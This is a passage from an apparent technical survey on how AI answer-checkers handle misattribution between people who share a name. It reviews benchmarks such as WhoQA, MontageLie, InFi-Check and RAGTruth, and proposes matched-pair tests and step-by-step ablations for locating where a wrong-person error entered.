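*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar benchmark, WhoQA, with 5,152 questions about Wikipedia subjects that share a name. A typical question is about George Washington's occupation and comes with passages about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist. With one passage at a time, the 11 models tested were right at least 91.8% of the time. With all the passages together, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 83.8% for Llama 3 70B, from 97.9% to 36.0% for GPT-3.5, and from 95.9% to 28.2% for Qwen1.5 72B. Adding a few examples and a warning that the passages might conflict raised accuracy to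 58.9% for GPT-3.5 and 66.8% for Qwen1.5 72B.

These drops show that namesakes cause trouble even when each passage is easy to read, but they don't measure misattribution. For each model, Pham and colleagues reviewed up to 100 questions for which it had given none of the right answers. GPT-3.5 had declined to answer 99% of them, often pointing out that several people had the name, which is a safe response. Qwen had declined only 8%, and often picked one person without mentioning the others.

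Conversely, the scoring counts a response as correct if it includes the right answer for every namesake, even if it doesn't say which answer belongs to whom. For example, "George Washington was a president, military officer, inventor and jazz trombonist" would pass.

### Evidence from newer models

More recent studies of newer models on related tasks suggest that good sources help a great deal, but that the models still cannot reliably tell namesakes apart.

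*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) asked models whether two names from the history of the Mongol world referred to the same person. Given only the names, every model was wrong on all seven pairs whose similar names were misleading. Models that also received source material scored between 86.7% and 100% on 60 pairs written in different scripts. Because the two results come from different pairs, they don't show how much sources would have helped with the seven misleading pairs.

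Sorting scientific papers among authors with the same name appears to be harder. *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on about 5,000 papers by 50 authors. Gemini did best, with an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing. These models are already about a year old. The task also differs from checking a biography because a paper reveals little about its author's life, though many web pages about private individuals also reveal little about their lives.

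### How much context each claim needs

Grouping works on the whole answer. Another approach is to write each claim so that a checker can tell whom it is about without reading the rest of the answer. SAFE, a successor to FActScore, rewrites claims this way. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls the problem SAFE addresses here "reference ambiguity".

Replacing "she" with a name doesn't identify the person when several people share that name. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) uses the example of an answer about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which claims she was a medallist at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a checker can match it to evidence about someone else. Calling her "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" makes the mismatch visible. Adding that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF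 would go too far, because a checker would then reject true claims whenever a page omitted either detail.

Gunjal and Durrett call a claim with the right amount of context a *molecular fact*. It has to meet two conditions:

- It identifies the people and events as clearly as the original answer did.
- Of all the rewordings that do this, it is the one that the largest number of documents would support.

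A molecular fact is a claim with just enough added detail to identify its subject. A profession is usually a good choice, since it separates most namesakes and most pages about a person mention it. To write molecular facts automatically, Gunjal and Durrett asked GPT-4 whether several people share the name and what would distinguish them, such as a profession, place or birth year, then had it add that detail to the claim. The first step depends on what GPT-4 learned in training, so it is likely to miss a namesake who isn't well known.

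They tried the method on 726 claims from AmbigBio. A small entailment-type checker compared each claim with the pages of everyone with the same name. A supported claim counted as correct only if the right person's page supported it.

| How the claims were written | Supported claims judged correctly | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Rewritten with a simple prompt | 84.3% | 33.6% |
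| Rewritten with SAFE's prompt | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 81.5% | 38.8% |

The last column is the checker's sensitivity. Better wording raised it considerably, but the checker still missed over 60% of the unsupported claims. The three rewriting methods differ too little to rank with confidence. The overall accuracies imply that only about 116 of the claims were unsupported, so the checker caught about six more with molecular facts than with the simple prompt.

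Adding too much context to a claim also causes errors. In a separate experiment, a claim that an album came out in 2018 was rewritten as a claim about the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album. A passage that confirmed the date but didn't call the album a compilation no longer supported the claim. In an experiment based on 812 claims, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that added details could cause this problem for 1.7% of them with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple prompt.

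*DnDScore* (2024) gives the checker both versions. The checker judges only the short one and uses the longer one for context. *TriQua* (2026) also keeps context attached to each fact. For example, from a sentence about the footballer Ronaldo, it records that he won a cup and links this to the fact that he was playing for Corinthians at the time.

### True statements in a misleading order

Even when every claim is about the right person, an answer can connect the claims falsely. Suppose an answer reads, "A jury convicted the accountant Tobias Renwick of fraud. His partner Helen Marsh then reported him to the police." Both events happened, but Marsh reported Renwick before the jury convicted him. The wrong order suggests that Renwick committed a second offence after his conviction. Neither FActScore nor D-FActScore would detect this error, because the same page supports both facts.

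Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a benchmark of such texts called MontageLie. They had GPT-4o-mini break 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had the model write a new story in the shuffled order. In one case, a man was violent before his partner left him and went out with someone else. The altered version put the outing first, so that she seemed to have provoked him.

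Existing checkers were little better than chance at telling the true stories from the altered ones. FActScore had an AUROC of 0.50, and three checkers that work sentence by sentence reached at most 0.57. GPT-4o-mini did better, at 0.64, when it judged the whole text at once.

Zheng and colleagues' own method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and adds a score for the order of the events:

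order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order ÷ all pairs of events)

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the share of facts that are events. If we count only the two events in the Renwick example, both are supported, so FActScore is 100%, but their order is reversed, so the order score and DoveScore are both 0.

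On the benchmark, DoveScore reached 0.65, barely above GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. On the stories with the fewest changes, it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o-mini, at 0.58 against 0.59. Because the stories are fictional and were deliberately altered, the results don't show how often search-based answers mislead in this way.

### A procedure for checking an answer about a person

These methods can be combined into a check that a person can do by hand or a developer can automate:

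1. Write down whom the question is about, with one detail that distinguishes them, such as a profession or town.
2. List everyone in the sources with the same or a similar name. A prompt in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) has a model do this, noting each person's dates and field, before it looks for contradictions. If it isn't clear whom the user means, ask. *mimeo* stops when it is running without a user who could choose.
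3. Sort the sources by person, and set aside any that don't identify their subject.
4. Split the answer into claims, and group those that a reader would take to be about the same individual. Add the distinguishing detail to each claim.
5. Check each claim only against that individual's sources. For the person in the question, use the sources that step 3 sorted under that person, even if another namesake fits the answer better.
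6. Look for any unsupported claim in the other people's sources. Chiang and Lee's annotators did this too. A match on a namesake's page points to merging. If the claim is false and nothing in any source matches it, it is a fabrication.
7. Read the answer as a whole for claims that are true separately but misleading in that order.

Names alone are not enough for step 3. *HELEA* (2026) tested exact name matching on pairs of database entries. On two standard benchmarks, the method ranked the right match first 82.5% and 99.9% of the time. On pairs whose entries shared a name, whether or not they referred to the same thing, its accuracy was 41.1% and 45.7%.

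Suppose that someone asks about the architect and the system replies, "Tobias Renwick's second library opened in Leeds in May 2018. He has a 2019 fraud conviction. In 2021 a client sued him over a collapsed roof." The procedure gives these results:

| Claim | Architect's sources | Accountant's sources | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architect's second library opened in Leeds in May 2018 | Supported | No match | Supported |
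| The architect has a 2019 fraud conviction | Unsupported | Same conviction, different man | Merging |
| A client sued the architect in 2021 over a collapsed roof | Unsupported | No match | Fabrication |

If the library article and the trial report were the knowledge source, the answer's FActScore would be 2/3. The architect's sources alone support only one of the three claims. D-FActScore's rule for choosing a page would produce a tie, because each man's article supports one claim, but the tie can be broken by checking which man the question is about.

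#### People without a page of their own

Methods such as D-FActScore need one page or set of pages per person, but most people have no Wikipedia article. The rule that picks the best-fitting page also has no option for "none of these", so it would link a private individual to the famous namesake whose page fits best, even if the fit is poor.

For *Namesakes*, Vasilyev, Altun and colleagues (2021) collected 1,000 news passages, each mentioning a name that could be confused with at least three entries in a collection of Wikipedia articles. In 724 of the passages, the name belonged to someone or something not in the collection. They chose unusually ambiguous names of people, places and organizations, so the share would be lower for ordinary news.

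When a person has no Wikipedia page, someone has to work out which web pages are about the same person. Chiang and Lee suggest following links, for example from a researcher's LinkedIn profile to a homepage and from there to a list of publications. They concede that this may not work when the pages contain too little information about the person. A court report that gives only a name, age and town may not link to anything.

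The procedure can also fail at step 2 if the search never returned the second person. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined 418 tools that AI agents use to look up records. Among those in general use that limit the number of results, about two in five did not indicate that more records existed. One lookup tool in a customer-service benchmark returns only the first customer with a matching name and zip code, so an agent using it has no reason to suspect that there is a second.

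#### Pages that mix namesakes

Sorting sources by person can still leave claims about different people together, because a page about one person often mentions others with the same name. Vasilyev and colleagues had annotators label 28,843 mentions of ambiguous names in Wikipedia articles. In 7,417 cases, about a quarter, the name meant someone or something other than the article's subject, often a relative. If an article about the architect mentions his uncle Tobias Renwick's bankruptcy, a checker that looks only at the page's title could accept a claim that the architect went bankrupt.

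Databases meant to distinguish between people contain similar errors. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports that an automatic system merged Eleonora Gonzaga (1493–1550), the mother of a Duke of Urbino, with a woman of the same name who lived a century later. Such mistakes can be uncommon. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a database generated by a language model, 98% of the merges between entries with the same name were correct. But if a database has combined two people, checking every claim against their shared entry will find support for facts about both.

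## Testing whether an automatic checker notices the wrong person

A developer who uses an automatic checker on answers about people needs to know how often it will accept a fact about someone else. Overall accuracy can't show this because it depends on the mix of errors in the test. The checker in the earlier example caught 90% of fabrications and 30% of misattributions, but scored 84% overall because nine in ten of the errors were fabrications. If the two were equally common, as they might be in answers about people with common names, the same checker would score 60%.

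The solution is to label every error in the test by kind, measure the share of each kind that the checker catches, and report its false alarms at the same cutoff. Most published results leave this out. MiniCheck, for example, had the lowest average regret in the 2026 audit of eight scorers. On a newer test, its balanced accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty texts flagged and the share of correct texts accepted, so it does not show which errors MiniCheck missed.

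### Errors planted by type

Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) built that newer test, InFi-Check-FG, in *InFi-Check*. They had language models summarize news and Wikipedia articles of 300 to 1,000 words. Three models voted on whether the article supported each sentence, and the strongest of the three rewrote the sentences that failed. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet then planted one known type of error in each summary. The test has 519 samples, 252 correct and 267 containing an error.

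The error types come from FRANK. Coreference errors are the most relevant to misattribution. Bai and colleagues created them by swapping pronouns, so that a sentence refers to the wrong person or thing, or by attributing two subjects' acts to one of them. In one article, the *San Antonio Express-News* first reported some charges, and a district attorney did not return requests for comment. The altered summary reads as though the newspaper had not returned the requests.

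Entity errors replace a name, such as the title of an actress's last play, with another from the article. Out-of-source errors add something the article doesn't contain. For example, one altered summary describes a man who defended a king against five attackers as "a renowned swordsman".

GPT-4.1 did most of the filtering, although Bai and colleagues describe the test as manually verified. Three people then checked 140 samples and found problems in two, both of which were supposed to be error-free, so the planted errors appear sound.

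Each model received an article and a summary, judged every sentence and named the type of any error. The table shows the percentage of samples each model labelled correctly, with the number of samples of each type in brackets.

| Model | Coreference (64) | Entity (21) | Out-of-source (38) | No error (252) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 76 | 84 | 85 |
| o3 | 44 | 62 | 82 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 42 | 57 | 61 | 41 |
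| GPT-4.1 | 42 | 76 | 63 | 76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 67 | 82 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 76 | 87 | 81 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 52 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o, one example in the prompt | 75 | 62 | 95 | 92 |
| Qwen3-8B, one example in the prompt | 70 | 52 | 50 | 80 |

Without an example in the prompt, six of these seven models labelled coreference errors correctly much less often than invented details. The seventh, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, did equally well on both. With one example, Qwen3-8B did better on coreference errors than on invented details, and GPT-4o did better on coreference errors than on entity errors. The example raised GPT-4o's coreference score by 25 points, so part of the original gap came from confusion about the label's meaning.

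The entity scores are especially uncertain because they are based on only 21 samples. Given one example, GPT-4o labelled 13 of them correctly (62%), and Bai and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 79%. GPT-5's results are also hard to interpret, since it labelled only 41% of the correct summaries as correct. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

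Some of the coreference and entity errors involve things other than people, and the actress's play and the newspaper are typical examples. Each sample also has only one article, so the test can't measure how often a checker accepts a conviction taken from a separate article about someone with the same name.

#### Whether the models missed the errors or mislabelled them

The table counts a model as wrong if it detects an error but mislabels it. For a person falsely accused of a crime, the label matters much less than whether the checker flagged an error. The appendix of *InFi-Check* breaks down the labels that three of the models chose when given one example in the prompt.

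| Model | Coreference errors labelled correctly | Flagged with another label | Accepted as correct | No recorded label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| o3 | 36 | 21 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10 | 40 | 11 | 3 |

The models still flagged most of the errors they mislabelled. DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled only 10 of the 64 coreference errors correctly but flagged 50 of them, usually as entity errors. Its sensitivity was therefore at least 78%, rather than the 16% obtained by counting only correct labels. GPT-4o flagged at least 92% and o3 at least 89%.

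The error types still differ somewhat. Across the three models, the sentence was accepted as correct in 16 of 192 judgements on coreference errors, 11 of 63 on entity errors and none of 114 on invented details. The models judged the same samples, so these counts are less informative than their size suggests. They still show that the models are moderately weak at noticing wrong names and references, rather than severely weak as the first table seems to show.

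The models missed reversed relationships between events, such as a false order or cause, much more often. GPT-4o accepted 18 of these 30 errors, DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted 15 and o3 accepted 11. A checker that catches most swapped names could therefore miss an answer that says a crime was reported to the police after the conviction, when the report actually led to the conviction.

There is no similar breakdown for GPT-5 or for any run without an example. GPT-4o's 50% on coreference errors can't be read as its sensitivity, because the number of mislabelled errors it flagged in that run is unknown.

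#### Checkers trained on planted errors

Bai and colleagues also trained two small models on 15,660 samples made in the same way from different articles. The version based on Qwen3-8B labelled all 64 coreference errors correctly, and the version based on Llama labelled 61 correctly. Neither accepted any of these errors as correct. The Qwen version wrongly flagged 30 of the 252 correct summaries, compared with about 20 for GPT-4o with one example.

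These checkers had an advantage because their training errors and the test errors were made the same way. Bai and colleagues therefore had a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2, insert a new set of errors. The trained checkers still labelled 89% and 91% of the coreference errors correctly, but the Llama version's score on entity errors fell from 90% to 38%. GPT-4o, given one example, correctly labelled 27% of the new coreference errors, 33% of the entity errors and 89% of the invented details.

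The checkers did much worse on FRANK, whose errors come from real summarization systems. They labelled 21% and 24% of its coreference errors correctly, while five models without this training scored between 3% and 13%. The trained checkers labelled only 9% and 11% of invented details correctly. Bai and colleagues point out that these scores are too low when a summary contains several errors, because a model usually names only one. Even so, the trained checkers did not show the large advantage on invented details that they had in the planted test.

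Learning the error types may help a checker even if its users only need a yes-or-no answer. When Bai and colleagues trained the Qwen version on the same samples without the types, its balanced accuracy on FRANK, scored as yes or no, was 72.0% instead of 80.8%. But Xu and colleagues, whose HAD detector also names error types, found that their yes-or-no version did better than the full one on several outside tests. A developer who looked only at overall scores might reasonably choose the yes-or-no version, which doesn't show which errors involved the wrong person.

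#### Correct additions as a blind spot

Another test seems to point the other way. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four large models to list every unsupported detail in a set of news summaries. They then examined 150 details that each model had missed. For all four, the most common kind was a correct fact that the article did not contain. For example, one summary said a spacecraft had landed on the asteroid Ryugu, when the article said only that it had landed on an asteroid.

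However, a true addition is not a fabrication, and the models probably missed these details because they had learned them in training. When annotators replaced the true details with similar but false ones, such as a different British city, the checker caught 88.1% of the false ones. Peisakhovsky and colleagues used a separate category for facts that were individually correct but wrongly combined, which is close to misattribution. Their count includes only the errors that the models missed, so it can't be used to calculate sensitivity for that category.

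These findings matter for checks on famous people because a model may accept an unsupported statement about a politician when its training data included the same fact, and then accept the citation beside it. The model has no such data about a private individual.

### What the common benchmarks can measure

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is probably the best-known collection of errors from retrieval-based systems. Six models used supplied documents to answer everyday questions, describe restaurants and other businesses, and summarize news articles, producing 17,790 responses. Human annotators marked the words that were wrong and classified each error as a *conflict* with the documents or as *baseless* information, and as evident or subtle.

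Annotators would normally label a role swap "conflict", as they would a wrong number or a misspelled name. If an answer gives an architect an accountant's conviction, they could label it "conflict" or "baseless", depending on which man's article they compare it with. "Baseless" also covers more than fabrication, because Niu and colleagues apply it to details that may be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the documents don't mention.

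In RAGTruth, only the news summaries are likely to draw on many sources that name several people. Baseless information was also much more common than conflicts, especially in the answers to everyday questions. A checker's overall score therefore depends mainly on how well it detects baseless information.

RAGTruth's original labels are also incomplete. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that when annotators reviewed 408 RAGTruth answers again, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. A checker that found the missing errors would have lost points for false alarms under the old labels. Yu and colleagues relabelled all 2,675 answers in the test portion and found 1.68 times as many answers with errors as the original labels had.

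Their own checker splits an answer into claims, compares each claim with overlapping sections of the source, and then compares it with the full text. On the relabelled answers, it flagged 92.0% of those with errors, but it recognized only 40.9% of the cases where an answer contradicted its source. A single prompt to GPT-4o mini recognized 27.5%. As with *InFi-Check*, some of the missed contradictions may still have been flagged under the other label.

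Researchers still use RAGTruth without its error types. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public benchmark for retrieval-based systems with human labels precise enough to test a detector word by word, but uses only its everyday questions. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the same questions and combines all four error labels into one. Neither paper's results show how its detector handles a news story with a defendant, a victim and two witnesses.

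FaithBench tests whether summaries are faithful to their source text. Its annotators distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors. Most role swaps would count as intrinsic, and inventions as extrinsic. But when Xu and colleagues tested their detector on FaithBench, they also reduced the labels to yes or no.

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model's answer keeps to a document supplied with the question. According to *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), FACTS doesn't release the models' answers and their labels, so outsiders can't sort the errors by kind. The paper introduces a benchmark whose labels closely follow those of FACTS. Annotators mark each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Separating "contradicted" from "not mentioned" would help to isolate role swaps, but the benchmark converts the labels into a single verdict on the whole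 answer. The labelling was also difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time.

PersonQA, a test from OpenAI, contains only questions about people, and it is *closed-book*, meaning that the model answers from memory. An answer that gives one person another's job counts as wrong, just as an invented job would. Models can mix people up even without a search. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined 245 false answers to Japanese knowledge questions and found many that replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. Without sources, nobody can tell whether the model misread something or made it up.

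| Test | Do the sources name several people? | Does it label error types? | Does it cover named people? | What would a misattribution score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InFi-Check-FG | Some news and Wikipedia articles do | Yes, six types | Yes, mixed with organizations and things | Usually a coreference or entity error |
| RAGTruth | Mainly the news articles | Yes, conflict or baseless | Some, with no separate score | Conflict, or baseless for some merged claims |
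| FaithBench | Depends on the passage | Yes, intrinsic or extrinsic | Some, with no separate score | Usually intrinsic, or "unfaithful" in a yes-or-no test |
| FACTS Grounding | Depends on the document | Not in the public data | Some, with no separate score | An answer not grounded in the document |
| PersonQA | It has no sources | No | Yes, all questions | A wrong answer, like an invention |

None of these tests combines sources about several people, a label for wrong-person errors and a separate score for claims about people. AmbigBio and AmbigDocs come closer on sources because they supply passages about namesakes, but they test the model that writes the answer, not the checker.

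### Detectors that look for invented names

Some detectors look for false names, dates and citations while a model is writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, that score each word using the model's internal activity. For training data, they had Claude search the web and mark the names, dates and other details in long answers as supported or not.

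The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of genuine details, it caught 72% of the false ones. The labels were imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling method found 80.6% of them and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as errors.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of this approach. Many factual errors assert a false relation between real things, so there is no single false entity to flag. "Tobias Renwick reported Helen Marsh to the police in 2017" contains two real names and a real year, but reverses who reported whom. A detector that checks each name and the year separately would miss the error. It is better suited to catching the collapsed roof in an invented lawsuit, because the roof itself is false.

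In practice the limit is less strict than the definition suggests, because the labelling method sometimes marked a longer phrase when no single name was wrong, so the probes were trained on some false relations too. They also did well on mathematics problems, where wrong answers contain no invented names. Obeso and colleagues did not report a separate sensitivity for false relations, so how often the probes miss them is unknown. They designed the probes to detect statements that are false in the world, not answers that contradict a supplied document.

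A detector made for retrieval-based systems might avoid that last problem. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests one on RAGTruth and on questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles. But it scores only whole answers, so its results don't show whether the detector flags a real name in the wrong role.

### Comparing repeated answers

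Other methods ask the model the same question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with the others. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups.

These methods plausibly catch fabrications better than misattributions. A model that invents a detail to fill a gap may invent a different one each time, whereas a model that misreads a trial report is given the same report on every attempt and may misread it the same way. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) makes a similar distinction between errors caused by missing knowledge, which tend to vary from one attempt to the next, and "stubborn" errors, which recur and so defeat methods based on consistency.

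Suppose a system answers a question about the architect Tobias Renwick ten more times. Eight of the answers include a fraud conviction that belongs to another man with the same name, and one includes an invented lawsuit. Applied to a single claim, SelfCheckGPT's scoring gives 0 for each answer that supports the claim and 1 for each that doesn't, then takes the average. The conviction scores 0.2 and the lawsuit 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method flags the lawsuit and accepts the conviction.

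The evidence for this argument is weak. The closest comparison by error type is in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), which tested ways to catch AI agents' false statements about the tools they had used. Comparing repeated answers caught 38% of invented tool calls and 48% of invented sources, compared with 41% of misreported facts and 52% of misreported counts from tool output. These figures don't suggest that inventions are much easier to catch this way. However, an invented tool call is quite different from an invented detail about a person, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

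Comparing repeated answers does not reliably detect invented details in long texts either. Obeso and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.71 on details in long answers, compared with 0.81 and 0.91 on short trivia questions. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT compared each answer with ten others and flagged only 14.3% and 16.7% of the answers that contained errors.

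Niu and colleagues compared SelfCheckGPT, which checks answers against one another, with a direct check against the documents, using GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge for both. SelfCheckGPT flagged 71.9% of the answers with errors, and the direct check flagged 92.3%. However, only 37.1% of the direct check's flags were correct, compared with 49.7% of SelfCheckGPT's. None of these studies separates misread facts about people from invented ones.

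The argument also assumes that the system misreads the sources the same way every time. If the sources describe two men called Renwick, the system may pick the right one on some attempts and the wrong one on others, and the disagreement would expose the error. Repeating the search as well as the answer could change which man's pages the model receives. Rewording the question might also help reveal the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from those that recur under every phrasing, and asks whether the two need different methods of detection. A direct test would collect known fabrications and misattributions, keep the sources fixed, and count how often each error recurs over ten attempts.

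### A matched-pair test

A developer can measure the difference between the two failures without waiting for a better benchmark. The developer takes a true sentence about a person and writes two false versions, one with an invented detail and one with a detail that belongs to someone else in the same source. Each false version is paired with the true sentence and differs from it only in that detail.

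Suppose a fictional news report reads: "In March 2020 a Hull court jailed Colin Dace for forgery and a witness, Amy Holt, for perjury."

| Version | Sentence | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| True | A Hull court jailed Colin Dace for forgery | Supported |
| Invented detail | A Hull court jailed Colin Dace for arson | Unsupported |
| Moved detail | A Hull court jailed Colin Dace for perjury | Unsupported |

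The only difference between the false versions is that "perjury" appears in the report and "arson" does not. A simple count of words shared with the report should give the true and moved versions the same score, so it is a useful baseline. If a language model does no better than this count on the moved versions, it is not detecting who did what.

The steps are as follows:

1. Collect sources that give the same kind of fact about at least two people, such as an offence, a job, an age or a quotation.
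2. Write the three versions for one person in each source. The invented detail should be of the same type as the true one and about as plausible.
3. Have two people confirm that the source supports the true version and neither of the others.
4. Give the checker each version separately, with the full source, in random order.
5. Use the same cutoff for all versions, and record separately whether the checker raised an alarm and whether it named the right kind of error.

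The sources should be about little-known or fictional people. Peisakhovsky and colleagues use an article that gives Neil Armstrong's age as 38 and Buzz Aldrin's as 39, and a summary that gives both ages as 39. This is a good example of a detail moved from one person to another, but a model may know Armstrong's age and spot the error without reading the article.

Suppose a checker judges 200 sets of three sentences. It flags both false versions in 120 sets, only the invented detail in 60, only the moved detail in 10 and neither in 10. Then:

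sensitivity to invented details = (120 + 60) ÷ 200 = 90%

sensitivity to moved details = (120 + 10) ÷ 200 = 65%

gap = (60 − 10) ÷ 200 = 25 percentage points

Only the sets in which the checker caught one false version and missed the other contribute to the gap. If b is the number in which it caught only the invented detail, c the number in which it caught only the moved one, and n the number of sets, the standard error of the gap is:

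√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error here is √57.5 ÷ 200, or about 3.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 18 to 32 points. This assumes the sets are independent, which is a reason to use only one set from each article. The share of true sentences that the checker flagged should be reported with these figures, because a checker that flags everything would have perfect sensitivity and no gap.

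Moving an offence from one defendant to another tests only one type of misattribution. Role swaps, quotations given to the wrong speaker and charges reported as convictions each need a separate test set and score. Testing whether the checker detects that two people have been merged into one requires sources about different people with the same name. The developer should run this test twice, first with only the sentence and its cited passage, then with the user's question and all the sources. If the sentence gives only the shared name, the checker cannot detect the error in the first run. The increase in sensitivity in the second run measures how much the added context helps.

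Planted errors are easier to count than natural ones, but they may be easier or harder to detect. Niu and colleagues labeled naturally occurring answers because artificial errors can differ substantially from real ones, and the trained checkers' low scores on FRANK suggest the same problem. A developer should therefore also collect real answers about people, have reviewers sort the false claims into misattributions and fabrications, and calculate the checker's sensitivity to each. If the matched pairs show a 25-point gap and the real answers show none, the planted sentences probably don't resemble the system's real mistakes.

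## Finding the step at which the error entered

A reviewer can establish that "The architect Tobias Renwick has a 2019 fraud conviction" is false, but can't tell from the sentence how the system came to write it. The search may have returned only pages about the accountant with the same name, or the passage about the trial may have lost the word "accountant". The model may also have received clear pages about both men and confused them, or have learned about the fraud in training. These causes need different repairs, and a developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time and asking the question again.

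### Four changes, in order

The developer should first save the exact passages the model received, because a new search may return different ones. The developer should then ask the question repeatedly with those passages and count how often the false claim appears. Suppose it appears in 16 of 20 answers. The passages include the library article and a fragment of the trial report that reads "In June 2019 a Hull jury convicted Tobias Renwick of fraud". The report's headline, "Hull accountant guilty of fraud", was in a different fragment, which the search didn't return.

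1. Replace all the search results with passages known to be about the architect. If the claim disappears, it depended on what the search returned. If it persists, the model is either misreading good passages or answering from memory.
2. Put the original passages back and remove one at a time. If the claim appears in 15 of 20 answers without the library article but in none without the trial fragment, the fragment is the source of the trouble.
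3. Restore the headline to that fragment, along with any names that its pronouns refer to. If the count falls to 1 in 20, the missing text mattered. If it stays near 16, the model confuses the two men even when the text distinguishes them.
4. Change a fact in the sources, such as the year of the conviction from 2019 to 2016, and see whether the answer follows. An answer that now gives 2016 took the year from the passage. One that still gives 2019 did not.

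If a change removes the error, the error depended on what was changed, but it may have had other causes too. In this example, either a better search or a restored headline would have prevented the false claim. It makes sense to repair both, since the headline would also help the next time the search returns the wrong man.

The replacement passages in the first test should be similar to the originals in number and length. Otherwise the answer may change only because the model receives less text. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) took this precaution in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, running each question once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of matching structure and length.

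The second test is informative when the claim disappears, but hard to interpret when it survives, because two newspapers may have covered the trial and removing one report leaves the other. Abbas and colleagues measured how well the effect of removing single passages shows whether an answer came from the sources or from the model's memory, and found an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. A method that removes many random combinations of text reached 0.51 on the one model they tried it on. A developer should therefore remove all the accountant's pages together before concluding that the claim came from somewhere else.

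### Searches that match the name

If the first test suggests that the error came from the search, the cause is usually visible in the queries. A query containing only a name is the same for everyone with that name. In the collection of scientific papers used in *"PRISM" Is Not All You Need*, 28,152 of the 144,523 papers share their short name with an average of 8.33 others. A keyword search still ranks those papers, but partly by irrelevant features such as title length. In Renwick's case, the developer should check whether every query included the word "architect" and, if not, whether adding it back retrieves the right pages.

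The obvious fix is an identity filter, which compares each result with known facts about the person. *ADAM* (2025) describes a system for biographical questions that looks for an exact match in a database of people and, at least when the query is an image, filters candidates by nationality and date of birth. Zhang and Sun's title rule, described earlier, works similarly. It reduced unwarranted answers but also lost some correct ones.

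Filters work less well for private individuals, because many pages about them give no birth date or nationality. Discarding every page that lacks these details would remove much of the genuine evidence. It is safer to discard only pages that contradict the known facts and to mark the rest as unidentified, so the model doesn't rely on them for damaging claims.

Sometimes the question doesn't identify a particular person, and the system has to ask. Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, tested this on AI agents that send emails, edit documents and update customer records. A typical instruction was to email Alex about a launch when there was more than one Alex. The agents always chose the right tool, but those that acted directly picked the wrong person or object in 24% to 26% of runs. Agents that had to settle who or what was meant before acting, and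 asked or held back if they couldn't, made no such errors but completed fewer tasks.

The tasks were built to be confusing, so a quarter is not an estimate of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, and a system that stops whenever a name is unclear will do well on this measure. Still, the trade-off seems good for questions about crimes or misconduct, where one extra question is a small inconvenience to the user. The system will only have a reason to ask if the search returns pages about both people.

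### Passages that lose their subject

*Efficient RAG with Intent-Aware Retrieval and Semantics-Preserving Chunking* (2026) gives an example of the fault the third test checks for. A passage reads "He then announced his resignation shortly after the investigation concluded", but the man's name is in another passage. A simple check accepts the sentence because it is grammatical and long enough. If a model combines the passage with one about someone else, the answer attributes the resignation to the wrong person.

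How often this happens depends heavily on the length of the passages. de Moura Júnior, Lelong and Blangero (2026), in *Adaptive Chunking*, counted pairs of a name and a pronoun that refers to it:

share intact = 1 − (pairs with a passage boundary between them ÷ all pairs)

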